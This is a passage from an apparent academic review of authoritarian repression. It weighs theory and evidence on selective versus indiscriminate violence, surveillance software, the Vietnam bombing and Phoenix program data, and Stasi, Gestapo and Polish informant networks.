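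His claim that stable dictatorships seldom punish indiscriminately is also doubtful. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* concerns lethal and nonlethal tactics that are hard to observe and measure, so they may seem rare partly because researchers miss them. Information about individuals also need not lead to arrests. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him in 2004 and circulated the list through the bureaucracy in easy-to-use software. The listed voters' earnings fell by 5 percent. Most of them were presumably not radicals in Xu's sense, but punishing them at work took few state resources.

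### Paying and trusting the people who repress

Theories of the agency problem start from the fact that a ruler cannot repress alone. In 1989 Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's Stasi, ordered his officers to begin a planned round of arrests, and the local offices ignored him. In Xu's model, by contrast, the ruler decides to arrest the radicals and the arrests follow.

A ruler's agents have the most reason to leave when the ruler needs them most. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a regime's supporters as facing the same coordination problem as its opponents. Each opponent wants to attack only if enough others do, and each supporter's decision to defend the regime likewise depends on what other supporters do. An officer who expects colleagues to slip away has a reason to go first. The regime's strength therefore depends on what each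 side expects of the other, rather than on a fixed number of loyal troops. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, cite separate work by Tyson among models in which the ruler must compensate agents for repressing. Agents must be paid more as the threat grows, and at some point citizens may stop believing that the ruler will pay them.

Agents can also exploit the ruler's dependence on them. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Adam Przeworski distinguish two ways for a security agency to enrich itself. Through what they call "politics", it uses its influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power. Through "corruption", it makes money in ways that cost the ruler nothing directly. In their model, both ruler and agency are better off when "politics" is the agency's only option than when it can choose between the two. The army is a greater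 danger. Milan Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* that only soldiers can defeat a mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, and that a dictator who depends on them for this opens the way to military intervention in politics.

Lower officials can resist more quietly. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models a bureaucrat who disagrees with the regime and lets a protest go ahead while pretending nobody could have stopped it. Such officials do this more often when they know more about local conditions than their superiors do. The paper finds support for its model in Russian data from 2017 and 2018.

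In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Greitens (2016) describes how these fears shape the secret police. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides the security services into rival agencies and recruits from a trusted group, such as one family or region. No agency can then easily seize power, but the agencies withhold information from each other, and their officers know little about people outside that group. A ruler who mainly fears a popular uprising does better with a unified service that recruits widely. Such a service gathers better information and can punish more selectively, but it is better placed to remove the ruler. Greitens expects divided services to be more violent, partly because they know less about whom to target.

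Software could loosen this trade-off. One database can combine the records of agencies that refuse to communicate with each other, and an analyst from the ruler's home town can search a distant city's phone records without knowing anyone there. A ruler's police force might then be small, loyal and divided but still well informed. Xu reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that surveillance lets a ruler stop protests early and rely less on soldiers, which reduces the risk of a military takeover. Officials who failed to stop a protest would also find it harder to claim that the crowd was too large if the central government could count it on camera.

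A ruler would have fewer potentially disloyal agents to worry about, but those who remain would be concentrated in a few posts and may become more dangerous. Whoever runs the combined database can look up the ruler's allies as easily as the ruler's enemies, which would help them plot against the ruler. Dividing the police into rival agencies gives less protection if they all depend on one technical office. The software might also refuse some orders, depending on how its developers trained it.

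A ruler with fewer agents might also have less need to use repression to keep them loyal. *Repressive agent defections* presents a model in which leaders repress partly to influence their own agents, who might desert if they thought the leader was about to fall.

### Does repression leave the ruler blind?

In December 1989, a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu during his speech. He was visibly shocked, and was dead within four days. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained such cases with what he called the dictator's dilemma. Frightened people hide their opinions, so the more a dictator represses, the less he knows about threats and the less secure he is.

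Gehlbach and colleagues accept the first half of that argument, that repression hides discontent, but only part of the second, because repression also gives the ruler security forces that are ready to act. In their model the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always receives public applause. An unpopular ruler sometimes receives it too, and does so more often in a more repressive state. The ruler then decides whether to call out the security forces, and the opposition decides whether to rise up.

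Suppose both sides begin by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will rise only if it puts the chance of unpopularity above 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model:

- In a mildly repressive state, an unpopular ruler receives applause 10 percent of the time. Applause then means an 81 percent chance of real popularity, so the opposition stays at home and there is no dilemma.
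- In a more repressive state, an unpopular ruler receives applause half the time, and applause means only a 46 percent chance of popularity. The opposition will rise unless it sees troops. If calling them out costs 70 percent of what power is worth, the ruler does better to gamble on being popular, as Ceauşescu arguably did.
- In an extremely repressive state, an unpopular ruler receives applause 90 percent of the time, so it means little. But the forces are already on the payroll and calling them out costs only 20 percent of what power is worth. The ruler calls them out every time and survives.

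The danger is therefore greatest in the middle. Partly rigged elections can reduce it. In the second state above, the best election for the ruler is one that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular ruler wins 57 percent of the time. A win is then just believable enough to keep the opposition at home, and the ruler's chance of survival rises from 46 to 77 percent. The authors conclude that the dilemma is substantially about what the opposition believes, not only what the ruler knows.

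The model gives both sides the same information about the ruler's popularity, whereas surveillance would inform only the ruler. A ruler with a good system would know privately whether public support was genuine, and could save the cost of deploying troops when it was. But the opposition, without access to the data, could not tell whether a ruler who kept the troops in barracks was confident or bluffing, so secret knowledge would not deter it as a believable election result does. The model also leaves out the agency problem, because it assumes that the security forces always succeed once the ruler calls them out.

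### Technology that helps both sides

Dragu and Lupu base their model on the fact that opponents use phones and social media too. In their model, a government puts effort into preventing an opposition group from organising, while the group puts effort into mobilising people. The government falls only if prevention fails and mobilisation then succeeds. New technology makes both prevention and mobilisation easier.

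In this model, new technology always increases prevention, even when it helps only the opposition. Easier surveillance directly encourages prevention, as does the regime's expectation that opponents will use new tools of their own. The group's effort may rise or fall, because organising becomes easier but is also more likely to be wasted.

New technology can also raise or lower the government's risk of falling. If prevention fails half the time and an opposition that gets past it wins 40 percent of the time, the risk is 20 percent. If new technology lets prevention fail only 30 percent of the time but raises the opposition's chance of winning to 50 percent, the risk drops to 15 percent. If the opposition's chance rises to 80 percent instead, the risk grows to 24 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the theory does not establish which case is more likely. It does imply that technology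 should not be judged only by the protests that reach the street, since that count leaves out the groups that the government stopped earlier.

The model contains a single opposition group and no bystanders, so the government never has to find its opponents among other people and never creates new opponents by arresting the wrong person. The model is therefore better suited to studying how much a government will repress than how selectively.

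Successful prevention may also make the ruler's supporters complacent. Slantchev and a co-author argue that people who benefit from the status quo have little incentive to defend it while it seems safe. Some rulers therefore stop preventing opposition and let it become threatening enough to mobilize their supporters, a strategy the paper calls the authoritarian wager. A ruler who used software to quietly remove every challenger would prevent protests, but might have few defenders if the software missed one.

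### When fear corrupts the data

Surveillance systems rely on what people say and do, and people who know about the surveillance may change both. In *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues divide a dictator's work into knowing what people think and plan, influencing what they believe, and influencing how they behave. They argue that knowing has to come first because the other two depend on it. But censorship and punishment also reduce the information a dictator can collect.

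The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that software for choosing which posts to censor became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, though material from freer countries helped. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace apply a similar argument to government as a whole in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In democracies, elections, a free press and open argument help expose a system's mistakes. A dictatorship that trains software on censored speech and acts on the results may produce more data that confirm its errors.

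The invented country of one million people can show how large the effect might be. Suppose the police arrest anyone who posts strong criticism online. At first, 80 percent of the 1,000 radicals and 0.2 percent of everyone else post such criticism. The police arrest about 2,800 people, of whom 800 are radicals, so precision is 29 percent and each radical costs about 7,000 to find and jail. Once people learn what the police are doing, only 20 percent of the radicals and 0.1 percent of everyone else still post it. Precision falls to 17 percent and the cost per radical rises to about 12,000, above the 10,000 at which public goods become better value. Four in five radicals are still free, and the police now have less information about them.

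Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe an opposite loop, in which authoritarian governments collect huge datasets through surveillance and can pass them to domestic companies. The companies use the data to build better AI, which improves surveillance and so produces more data. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz also think censorship harms research in general, and leave open which effect will be stronger. The two loops may involve different kinds of data. Fear changes what people write about the government but not their faces or gait, so footage of frightened people can still be used to train a system to recognise them. Fear should therefore harm software that infers loyalty more than software that tracks a known suspect.

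Newer language models weaken part of Yang's argument, because they learn from text written all over the world and do not have to learn what dissent sounds like from a censored country's own posts. They still need information about each citizen. If someone has stopped writing about politics, even an excellent model has little text from which to infer their views, although their purchases, contacts and movements may reveal those views.

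Xu concedes that preventive repression may make people hide more and so worsen the ruler's information in the long run. His suggested remedy for the ruler is to keep most repression mild and out of sight while publicising a few cases as a deterrent. Publicity deters people, but it also shows them what to hide. Keeping most repression out of sight fits poorly, however, with Kalyvas's account of civil war, in which selective punishment works because people see it and believe that the victims did something to deserve it.

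## Evidence from civil wars on selective and indiscriminate violence

Kalyvas's theory predicts where armed groups will kill selectively and how indiscriminate killing will affect their control. Testing it requires records of who held each village and who died there, and few wars leave both kinds of record. Kalyvas first tested it in villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, and found support for it, though he has since called that setting limited. Much of the later evidence comes from Vietnam, where the American military rated thousands of hamlets, logged its air strikes and left behind a computer file on individual suspects.

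### Where each side kills

The ratings came from the Hamlet Evaluation System. American officers who lived in the districts filled in questionnaires about each hamlet, and a computer combined their answers into indices. One index placed each hamlet on a five-step scale from full government control to full insurgent control, based on the presence and activity of Vietcong units nearby.

Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher compared the system's ratings with its reports of violence. The Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled, those that were contested or those on the government's side. South Vietnamese and American forces bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong had full control. Contested hamlets had relatively little violence of either kind. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky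 and Kalyvas, 2011) reports that aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, and about four times as often as the most contested ones.

This is close to what the theory predicts, but the ratings may exaggerate the fit. Officers judged control partly by how active the Vietcong were, so a killing could itself lead an officer to mark a hamlet as leaning towards the insurgents. There is a broader problem if, as Kikuta and colleagues argue, armed groups bargain over control. If groups accept partial control where they expect killing civilians to work, standard regressions, including Kalyvas's own, overstate how much partial control causes the killing. Armed groups do sometimes give up territory without a fight, as in about a third of the transfers recorded in Africa between 2019 and 2023.

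### Bombing in Vietnam

An American general summed up the case for bombing villages to the journalist R. W. Apple as "No villages, no guerrillas: simple." He argued that the peasants would flee to refugee camps and the guerrillas would lose the people they depended on.

Kocher and colleagues tested whether bombing shifted control towards the government, using data on more than 10,000 hamlets from the second half of 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if an air strike landed within two kilometres of its centre in September. Of the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of the bombed ones were still fully controlled in December, compared with 51 percent of the others. Where the Vietcong had moderate control in July, half of the unbombed hamlets had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39 percent of the bombed ones.

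Pilots did not choose hamlets at random, however, and may have bombed places where the Vietcong were stronger than the ratings showed. To reduce this problem, the authors matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones of similar population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and earlier control. In the matched sample, bombing made a contested hamlet about 9 percentage points more likely to fall under Vietcong control. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, and the authors worry most about ground fighting. They also used each hamlet's July and August ratings to predict whether it would be bombed in September, then estimated the effect of that predicted bombing. This works only if the earlier ratings, given September's, were related to December control solely through the bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, think this condition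 is unlikely to hold.

Dell and Querubin made a better comparison by using the military's own security scores for hamlets. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5, which the computer rounded to a whole number before printing. A hamlet that scored 3.49 would appear as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, although they were practically identical. Air planners used the printed score as one of several factors in allocating weekly missions, so hamlets just below a cutoff received more bombs than hamlets just above it. During a trial in 1969, when the military computed the scores but did not distribute them, hamlets on either side of a cutoff had similar outcomes, so it is hard to attribute the later difference to anything except the printed score.

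The bombing helped the insurgents. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing raised the chance that a village had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. Overall, 38 percent of the sample had one. Bombing also raised the chance that the Vietcong's political branch was active by 25 points and the chance of a Vietcong attack by 9 points, and it made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. The general's plan depended on people moving away, and few did.

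These estimates apply to hamlets near a cutoff, and bombing might have had a different effect in places firmly on one side. They are still the strongest evidence that indiscriminate violence can backfire. The scoring system also reinforced its own results, because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made more bombing likely. The military had collected a great deal of information about places but not about individuals, so a pilot could not have known from even a perfect score which villagers to spare.

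### Why shelling seemed to work in Chechnya

Jason Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. He compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled ones. According to Dell and Querubin, he treated the shelling as close to random because the soldiers were often drunk and followed a policy of firing at random intervals.

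The findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Lyall counted insurgent attacks, but Kocher and colleagues point out that a village can be quiet either because the insurgents have lost it or because they hold it so firmly that they don't need to attack. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin also counted attacks and found an increase.

The length of a study also matters, since people may be frightened at once but take months to join a rebellion. Luke Condra and colleagues, whose work Dell and Querubin summarise, found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents in Afghanistan were associated with more insurgent violence over the following six weeks to six months, but found no such pattern in Iraq. In Vietnam, however, the damage was visible within three months of the September bombing, so a short study could have detected it.

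Differences in how the insurgents were organised offer a more convincing explanation. Chechen fighters belonged to small local bands, and their neighbours may have been able to persuade them to stop or leave. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy and could call on help from outside the village, so villagers had much less influence over them. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How Free Is Free Riding in Civil Wars*, argue that civilians under indiscriminate attack will flee or go over to the government if the rebels are too weak to protect them, and they give Chechnya as an example. A strong rebel group can benefit from the attacks. The Vietcong punished tax evaders by making them stay in hamlets that the government army was shelling. This explanation fits Kalyvas's theory well, but researchers proposed it after seeing the conflicting results, and none of these studies measured how much protection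 rebels could offer in each war.

The amount of violence may also matter. Yuri Zhukov finds that repression can provoke resistance at lower levels but suppress it at very high ones. Brandsch (2020), in *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, lists him among several researchers who argue that indiscriminate violence can work, either by coercing civilians or by separating them from the rebels. Brandsch thinks that many researchers look for the effect in the wrong place. For example, in November 1941, German soldiers hunting the partisans who had attacked a patrol in the Ukrainian village of Baranivka shot ten men chosen at random and burned most of the houses. The survivors may well have hated the Germans more afterwards, but the army may have been trying to frighten nearby villages.

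If Brandsch is right, comparing attacked villages with their neighbours could miss most of the benefit to the attacker, because the attacks frighten the neighbours too. Dell and Querubin looked for such effects in Vietnam and found little sign that bombing one village changed security in others nearby. Any effect on nearby villages tended to help the insurgents as well.

The Vietnamese results are weak evidence that indiscriminate repression would bring down an established dictatorship, because such a regime usually has no rival nearby to shelter its victims.

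### How harm to civilians affects informing

Civilians can also respond to violence by changing what they tell the authorities. Using declassified records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq, Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, found that coalition forces received fewer tips after they killed civilians and more after insurgents did. Together with Condra's result, this suggests that an army can lose information without a visible rise in attacks, so a commander who tracks only attacks may not notice the loss.

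Iraqis could often inform anonymously and with less risk of retaliation than Greek villagers faced, so anger or gratitude may have had more influence on their decision. The Iraqi result may therefore not apply where informing is more dangerous.

Fear of the army can also lead civilians to inform. In an unpublished 2012 paper that Kalyvas reviews, Rex Douglass argues that a believable threat of random attack led South Vietnamese civilians to name individuals, so that the army would target those people and spare everyone else. Communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. This pattern fits the idea that villagers gave names to protect themselves, but an army that already has names also has less reason to use artillery. Threats of random attack could help explain how the government got names even in contested and partly rebel-held areas.

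### Getting names in a rival's territory

Gonzalo Vargas collected data on control and violence in Barrancabermeja, the Colombian city where right-wing paramilitaries took several neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas. As the fight went on, violence became more selective, especially on the paramilitary side, as the theory predicts. Guerrillas who changed sides helped the paramilitaries kill selectively in guerrilla-held neighbourhoods. Each of these defectors could name many others and no longer needed protection in those neighbourhoods after leaving.

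The paramilitaries also kept killing in places they had already taken, where, according to the theory, violence should stop. According to Kalyvas's review, Vargas attributes these killings to a trade in stolen petrol, a protection racket, "social cleansing" and the enforcement of new rules of conduct. An armed group that can find individuals may therefore target them for reasons that have little to do with its rival. The guerrillas killed fewer people but relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which a study of murders alone would miss.

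Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi studied the conflict between Israel and the Palestinian factions in the West Bank and Gaza, where the difference in power was larger. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where its own control was incomplete, and it used a moderate amount where control was mixed. A weaker army could not have found its targets in areas its rivals held. Bhavnani and colleagues explain the pattern by dropping Kalyvas's assumption that the two sides are about equally strong and by allowing for competition between Fatah and Hamas.

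Kalyvas suggests that long wars with frequent changes of control also spread information, since each side once governed people who now live under the other. Cities may have the same effect, and Barrancabermeja and much of the Palestinian territories are urban. These conditions have little to do with computers, and both studies appeared years before the Israeli military used machine-generated target lists in Gaza. Both studies were designed to explain where violence happened, so neither shows whether selective violence in a rival's territory reduced resistance.

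### The Phoenix Program and its computer file

South Vietnam and the United States created the Phoenix Program in 1968 to find members of the Vietcong's civilian organisation, such as party officials, tax collectors and couriers. The program mainly shared information among dozens of police and intelligence operations. District offices kept lists of suspects and sometimes maps of hamlets with the occupants' names and photographs. Army units and village chiefs kept their own records. Clerks copied some of this information onto standard forms and then punch cards, and an IBM mainframe stored the data.

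*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analysed the surviving Phoenix file, which covers 73,712 suspects from July 1970 to December 1972. Officials classed about 49,800 of them as "neutralised", which meant that they had been killed (31 percent), had been captured (45 percent) or had defected to the government (24 percent). Capture was more common than killing, although Phoenix has a reputation as an assassination program.

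The computer database did little to help find suspects, because clerks opened about two-thirds of the files only after the suspect had died, been caught or changed sides. One of these files was on To Van Xiem, a North Vietnamese farmer's son who had worked for the communists for two decades. He was not on any blacklist when he gave himself up in March 1971, complaining of hardship and short rations. His interrogators wrote a thirty-page report with the names and details of 52 other people.

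Most identifications also depended on someone giving information. Douglass's figures imply that an agent or informer identified about two in five of the captives, and that more than one in five were listed as Vietcong because they confessed. Captured documents and an intelligence chart of the Vietcong's organisation accounted for most of the rest. Only about a third of the killings and captures came from operations aimed at a specific person.

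Local offices also graded the suspects they knew about. The fates of the people on each list were as follows:

| Local list | Suspects | At large | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wanted | 24,285 | 65% | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| Target | 15,687 | 40% | 18% | 30% | 12% |
| Most active | 8,136 | 23% | 15% | 51% | 11% |
| None | 25,588 | 0% | 24% | 43% | 33% |

Nobody in the bottom row was still at large, because clerks opened a file on an unlisted person only once that person was dead or in government hands. These unlisted people made up just over half of everyone neutralised, or about 45 percent if we exclude defectors, who mostly came in by themselves. So the lists missed many of the people the government eventually treated as Vietcong. Nearly two-thirds of the most wanted suspects were still listed as free when the records ended, though some may have been caught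 without anyone updating their files.

The Phoenix program mostly caught minor figures. Douglass reports that half of those neutralised held voluntary or support roles and only about a fifth were full party members. This may be because the Vietcong, like most organisations, had far more junior members than senior ones. Douglass thinks Phoenix posed a credible risk to rebels who might otherwise have worked openly and to civilians who were considering joining. That is plausible given the number of arrests, but the database does not show whether anyone was deterred.

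### How many of Phoenix's victims were innocent?

In the best-known estimate, Kalyvas and Kocher calculated that the Phoenix program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real Vietcong agent. They relied on a database field that marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified them. Since the beginning of 1971, the authorities had killed or captured 53 percent of the unconfirmed suspects but only 6 percent of the confirmed ones. Kalyvas and Kocher reasoned that the program caught the wrong people because real agents knew how to hide while innocent people stayed at home.

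Douglass traced this result to an error made when the data were converted to a modern format. Clerks recorded confirmation only for suspects who were still at large when their files were opened. For everyone else the field should have been blank, but the conversion filled it with "No". All 48,074 people whose files began with their death, capture or defection therefore looked like unconfirmed suspects. Kalyvas and Kocher had in effect compared people who were free when their files were opened with people who were not, which explains why the second group appeared to have been caught more often.

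The numbers fit this explanation. Clerks later updated 6.6 percent of all the files on suspects at large to show that the person had been neutralised, compared with about 6.1 percent of those on confirmed suspects. Confirmed suspects thus look much like anyone else whose file was opened early, and no longer seem unusually good at escaping.

The ratio of 38 to 1 should therefore not be used, nor should the related estimate that 40 to 55 percent of the people on the list were real Vietcong. But the correction does not show that the list was accurate, and no one knows how many of Phoenix's victims the authorities misidentified. Douglass believes that many suspects had verifiable links to the Vietcong, but a confession made in custody or a tip from an informer with a grudge would look the same in the database as good evidence. Some files record sentencing and release, which might provide a partial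 check on whether the captives were correctly identified. Nothing similar exists for the 15,438 dead, some of whom may have died in ordinary fighting before an official claimed them for the program.

Phoenix is a useful parallel for machine identification mainly because it shows the limits of a central database. Its computer could store and sort names but not produce new ones, so its records contained the errors of the people who supplied them. A system that infers names from phone records or camera footage would not need people to supply them, but its mistakes could be just as hard to find if officials kept only their own verdicts.

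### Problems with the evidence on selective violence

The evidence on selective violence is weaker than the evidence on bombing, partly because armed groups choose their victims. Dell and Querubin could compare nearly identical hamlets because a computer's rounding affected which ones were bombed. Selective killings have no similar element of chance. An armed group kills a particular person because of what it believes about that person, and only where it has enough information and access to act. If the village is quiet afterwards, the killing may have deterred people, or the group may already have been strong enough to keep the peace without it.

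Dell and Querubin's comparison of army and marine tactics in Vietnam has a milder version of this problem. The marines put soldiers in villages and paid for development, while the army relied on heavy firepower. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just inside the marines' region suffered fewer Vietcong attacks than hamlets across the boundary. The two sides had been similar beforehand, but the marines differed from the army in several ways at once. The comparison therefore suggests that restraint and local knowledge helped, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

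The records also use the perpetrators' labels. Phoenix counted everyone in its database as Vietcong, including people unknown to the programme until the day they were caught. Sixteen organisations reported to it, but unevenly. American and South Korean combat units entered few suspects, probably because they had their own reporting systems and were fighting larger battles. Douglass warns that a rise in total recorded deaths could mean a more intense war, more success in finding known suspects or a switch from arresting people to killing them.

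The files also don't record whether ordinary people thought the authorities were choosing their victims carefully. Kalyvas's explanation of why selective violence works depends on this perception, and Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that no available data from Vietnam could measure it.

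## Evidence from secret police archives on informant networks

The Phoenix file recorded what happened to suspects but contained much less about the people who had named them. The files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, contain far more about informants. Officers destroyed some of these files in late 1989, but protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country and saved much of the rest. Archivists have since pieced together many of the shredded pages.

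### How many informants the Stasi had

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informants, or 0.5 and 0.84 percent of the population, according to Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, gives one informant for every 89 citizens, which works out at roughly 190,000. Both papers take most of their local figures from the same historian, Helmut Müller-Enbergs, so the gap probably comes from different definitions of an informant. The Stasi used the label for people who did very different things:

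| Type of informant | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| General informants who reported on people around them | 53% |
| Loyal citizens, often officials, who supported the Stasi | 19% |
| People who provided logistical help | 18% |
| Experts for special missions | 4% |
| Informants who led other informants | 3% |
| Informants in contact with suspected enemies | 2% |
| Informants employed in foreign espionage | 1% |

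Lichter and colleagues describe the loyal citizens as people who openly supported the regime and usually did not spy. Leaving them out removes about 36,000 people, which is most of the gap. Steinert counts only four of the types, or 62 percent of the total, as mainly responsible for watching dissidents. That would be about 118,000 people, of whom fewer than 4,000 were in contact with suspected enemies. The larger totals are reasonable estimates of how many East Germans had some arrangement with the Stasi, but they exaggerate how many spied on the opposition.

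### Recruiting, paying and checking informants

Stasi officers chose their informants and generally turned volunteers away. Lichter and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that volunteers had already decided whom to report, whereas officers could look for somebody who worked or socialized with the person they wanted to watch. Informants kept their jobs and friends and met their handlers in secret. Some informed because they believed in socialism and others because they wanted help with their careers. Officers rarely used outright coercion to recruit them.

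The Polish secret police relied more on blackmail, at least when recruiting Catholic priests. Officers looked for priests who drank or had quarrelled with their bishops, and gathered compromising material on them. Some of these priests then passed on what parishioners had told them in confession, and the police used this to blackmail the parishioners into informing as well.

*The Price of Collaboration* (Piotrowska 2020) treats recruitment as a market. West German television, which reached most but not all of East Germany, made people less willing to inform and gave the Stasi more reason to want informants. Both changes should raise the price of an informant, but the number of informants could rise or fall. Informants in areas with reception received about 70 marks more in rewards each year, roughly the cost of an annual East German television subscription. Piotrowska's *The Stasi Files*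 describes the data as the folders of almost 300 informants, a small sample of the network. Still, the sum is small enough that the Stasi could apparently make up for some lost loyalty at little cost.

The rewards for handlers are harder to establish. County offices answered to a district office responsible for the security of its whole territory, and they had to register everyone they secretly monitored. An officer could therefore look busy by opening cases even on suspects who weren't dangerous, but none of these studies measures how often that happened.

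The Stasi checked suspicions in stages, beginning with an "operative identity check" on someone whose loyalty was in doubt. If officers found concrete evidence of what they called "negative-hostile" attitudes, they opened a more serious case, which could end in prison, recruitment as an informant or some quieter measure. Several informants could report on the same person. Comparing their accounts may have exposed some lies, but it could not correct the Stasi's idea of an enemy. Someone accurately reported for complaining about the government might still have been no threat to it.

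### Why so many denunciations were private

The Gestapo, unlike the Stasi, relied heavily on volunteers, many of whom had private reasons for informing. In Kalyvas's theory, fear of retaliation keeps villagers silent. That fear was largely absent in Nazi Germany because the victim's family had no rival army to turn to. Almost any benefit was therefore enough to motivate a denunciation, such as the ten marks Franz Mueller's neighbour gained by denouncing him.

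Kalyvas expects a group in full control to ignore such reports, but the Gestapo followed up many of them. One reason may be that the Nazi state had criminalised certain friendships, love affairs and remarks about the war, which usually only a neighbour, colleague or relative could witness. These were also the people most likely to have a private dispute with the accused. Gellately argues that harsher regimes need more public involvement. If this is right, regimes that reach further into private life also depend more on witnesses with private motives.

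Fear could also lead people to denounce others. *‘It's Not Gossip, It's True’* (Janssens, 2020) uses confidential police files from Guatemala's civil war to study civilians who reported neighbours, former friends and fellow villagers between 1970 and 1985. Many had personal or opportunistic motives, but others denounced people to survive the war. Janssens therefore questions whether historians should call such reports voluntary.

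The Stasi probably received fewer reports motivated by personal grudges because it refused volunteers, though a recruited informant could still dislike a colleague. Bergemann finds that denunciations can control people without being accurate, which suggests that the Gestapo had less reason to care whether they were true.

### Fewer prisoners, more quiet harassment

Steinert tested whether better information led the Stasi to imprison fewer people. In theory, better information reduces arrests by a regime determined to miss nobody, which Steinert calls power-maximising, and increases arrests by one that wants to save money, which he calls cost-minimising. Suppose a county office has 100 suspects, of whom 20 are real opponents. The power-maximising regime arrests all 100, but if informants clear 60 of the innocent suspects, it arrests only 40, and the share of those arrested who are real opponents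 rises from 20 to 50 percent. The cost-minimising regime might arrest only the 5 people it is sure about, and better information might raise that number to 15.

Steinert classifies East Germany as a power-maximising regime. Using county records from 1983 to 1988, he compared the number of informants at the end of each year with the number of political imprisonments in the next. Going from a low to a high density of informants was associated with about five fewer imprisonments. The result was similar when he divided the number of informants by the number of people under identity checks, which better measures how much an office knew about each suspect.

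Xu found the opposite in China, where surveillance increased targeted arrests. Both results fit Steinert's theory if China is cost-minimising, but we would need independent evidence of that, because otherwise the theory could explain any result.

Informants might also have reduced arrests by frightening people into silence. Steinert doubts this, partly because East Germans seldom knew who was informing. But they may have sensed how closely the Stasi watched their area. In a 2018 survey reported in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022), people from counties with more informants were more likely to say that someone had denounced them to the Stasi.

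Steinert also tried to isolate the effect of informants by using the strength of West German television signals, which influenced how many informants the Stasi deployed. This method works only if, after controlling for the Stasi's view of local dissent, television affected imprisonment only through the number of informants. Piotrowska argues that television also made informants less willing to serve, which casts some doubt on this assumption because reluctant informants may tell their handlers less.

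As imprisonment fell, the Stasi seems to have increasingly used what it called decomposition, which meant secretly ruining a dissident's life. Officers sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spread rumours within opposition groups and had employers demote people. They also broke into flats and removed objects so that the occupants would feel they were losing control. Several victims killed themselves. The Stasi used these measures more in counties with more informants, but this result is weaker than the one on imprisonment and loses statistical significance in several of Steinert's checks.

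The Stasi could also turn people's fear of informants against its opponents. According to Wunschik (2021), when prisoners refused to cooperate and seemed particularly dangerous, the Stasi sometimes made them look like informants. Fellow prisoners would then avoid them, so the Stasi did not have to punish them openly.

Repression also became less severe elsewhere in the Soviet bloc after Stalin's death, while the secret police in the Soviet Union and Bulgaria were getting better at gathering information. Steinert thinks better information helped make repression less severe, but the leaders and the politics also changed in those years. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is another reason for caution about this explanation, because its security services kept extensive files on the population, yet in 1988 the army destroyed Kurdish villages wholesale and used poison gas.

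### Informants and protest in Poland and Guatemala

The best-known statistical evidence that secret police provoke protest has weakened since publication. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their study of Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland. They had compared the number of secret police officers in each community with strikes by the Solidarity movement between 1980 and 1986. The police may have sent officers to places where they expected trouble, so Hager and Krakowski needed a cause of differences in police numbers that was unrelated to local discontent.

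The original analysis used the compromised priests to estimate the effect of secret police on protests. The Church decided where priests served and had no wish to help the police, so whether a community had a priest the police could corrupt was partly a matter of luck. Communities with such priests later had more secret police. The original estimate was that each additional officer raised protests by 0.15 standard deviations, but the analysis left the control variables out of one of its two stages. With the controls in both stages, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true effect could easily be zero.

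The effect on quieter resistance remained after the correction. Each additional officer reduced sabotage, measured by low output during supposedly voluntary Saturday work, by 0.17 standard deviations. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis covers only about 200 communities and that their other methods still link surveillance to protest. In their simpler comparisons over time, the link is 0.16 standard deviations per officer, though these comparisons are more vulnerable to the problem the priests were used to address.

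Their explanation for such a link, which is still worth considering, is that surveillance made some people angry and gave dissidents a reason to prove they were not informants. One man suspected of spying went on a public hunger strike to clear his name. A secret police force that spreads distrust may therefore push some people into open opposition, where it can at least see them.

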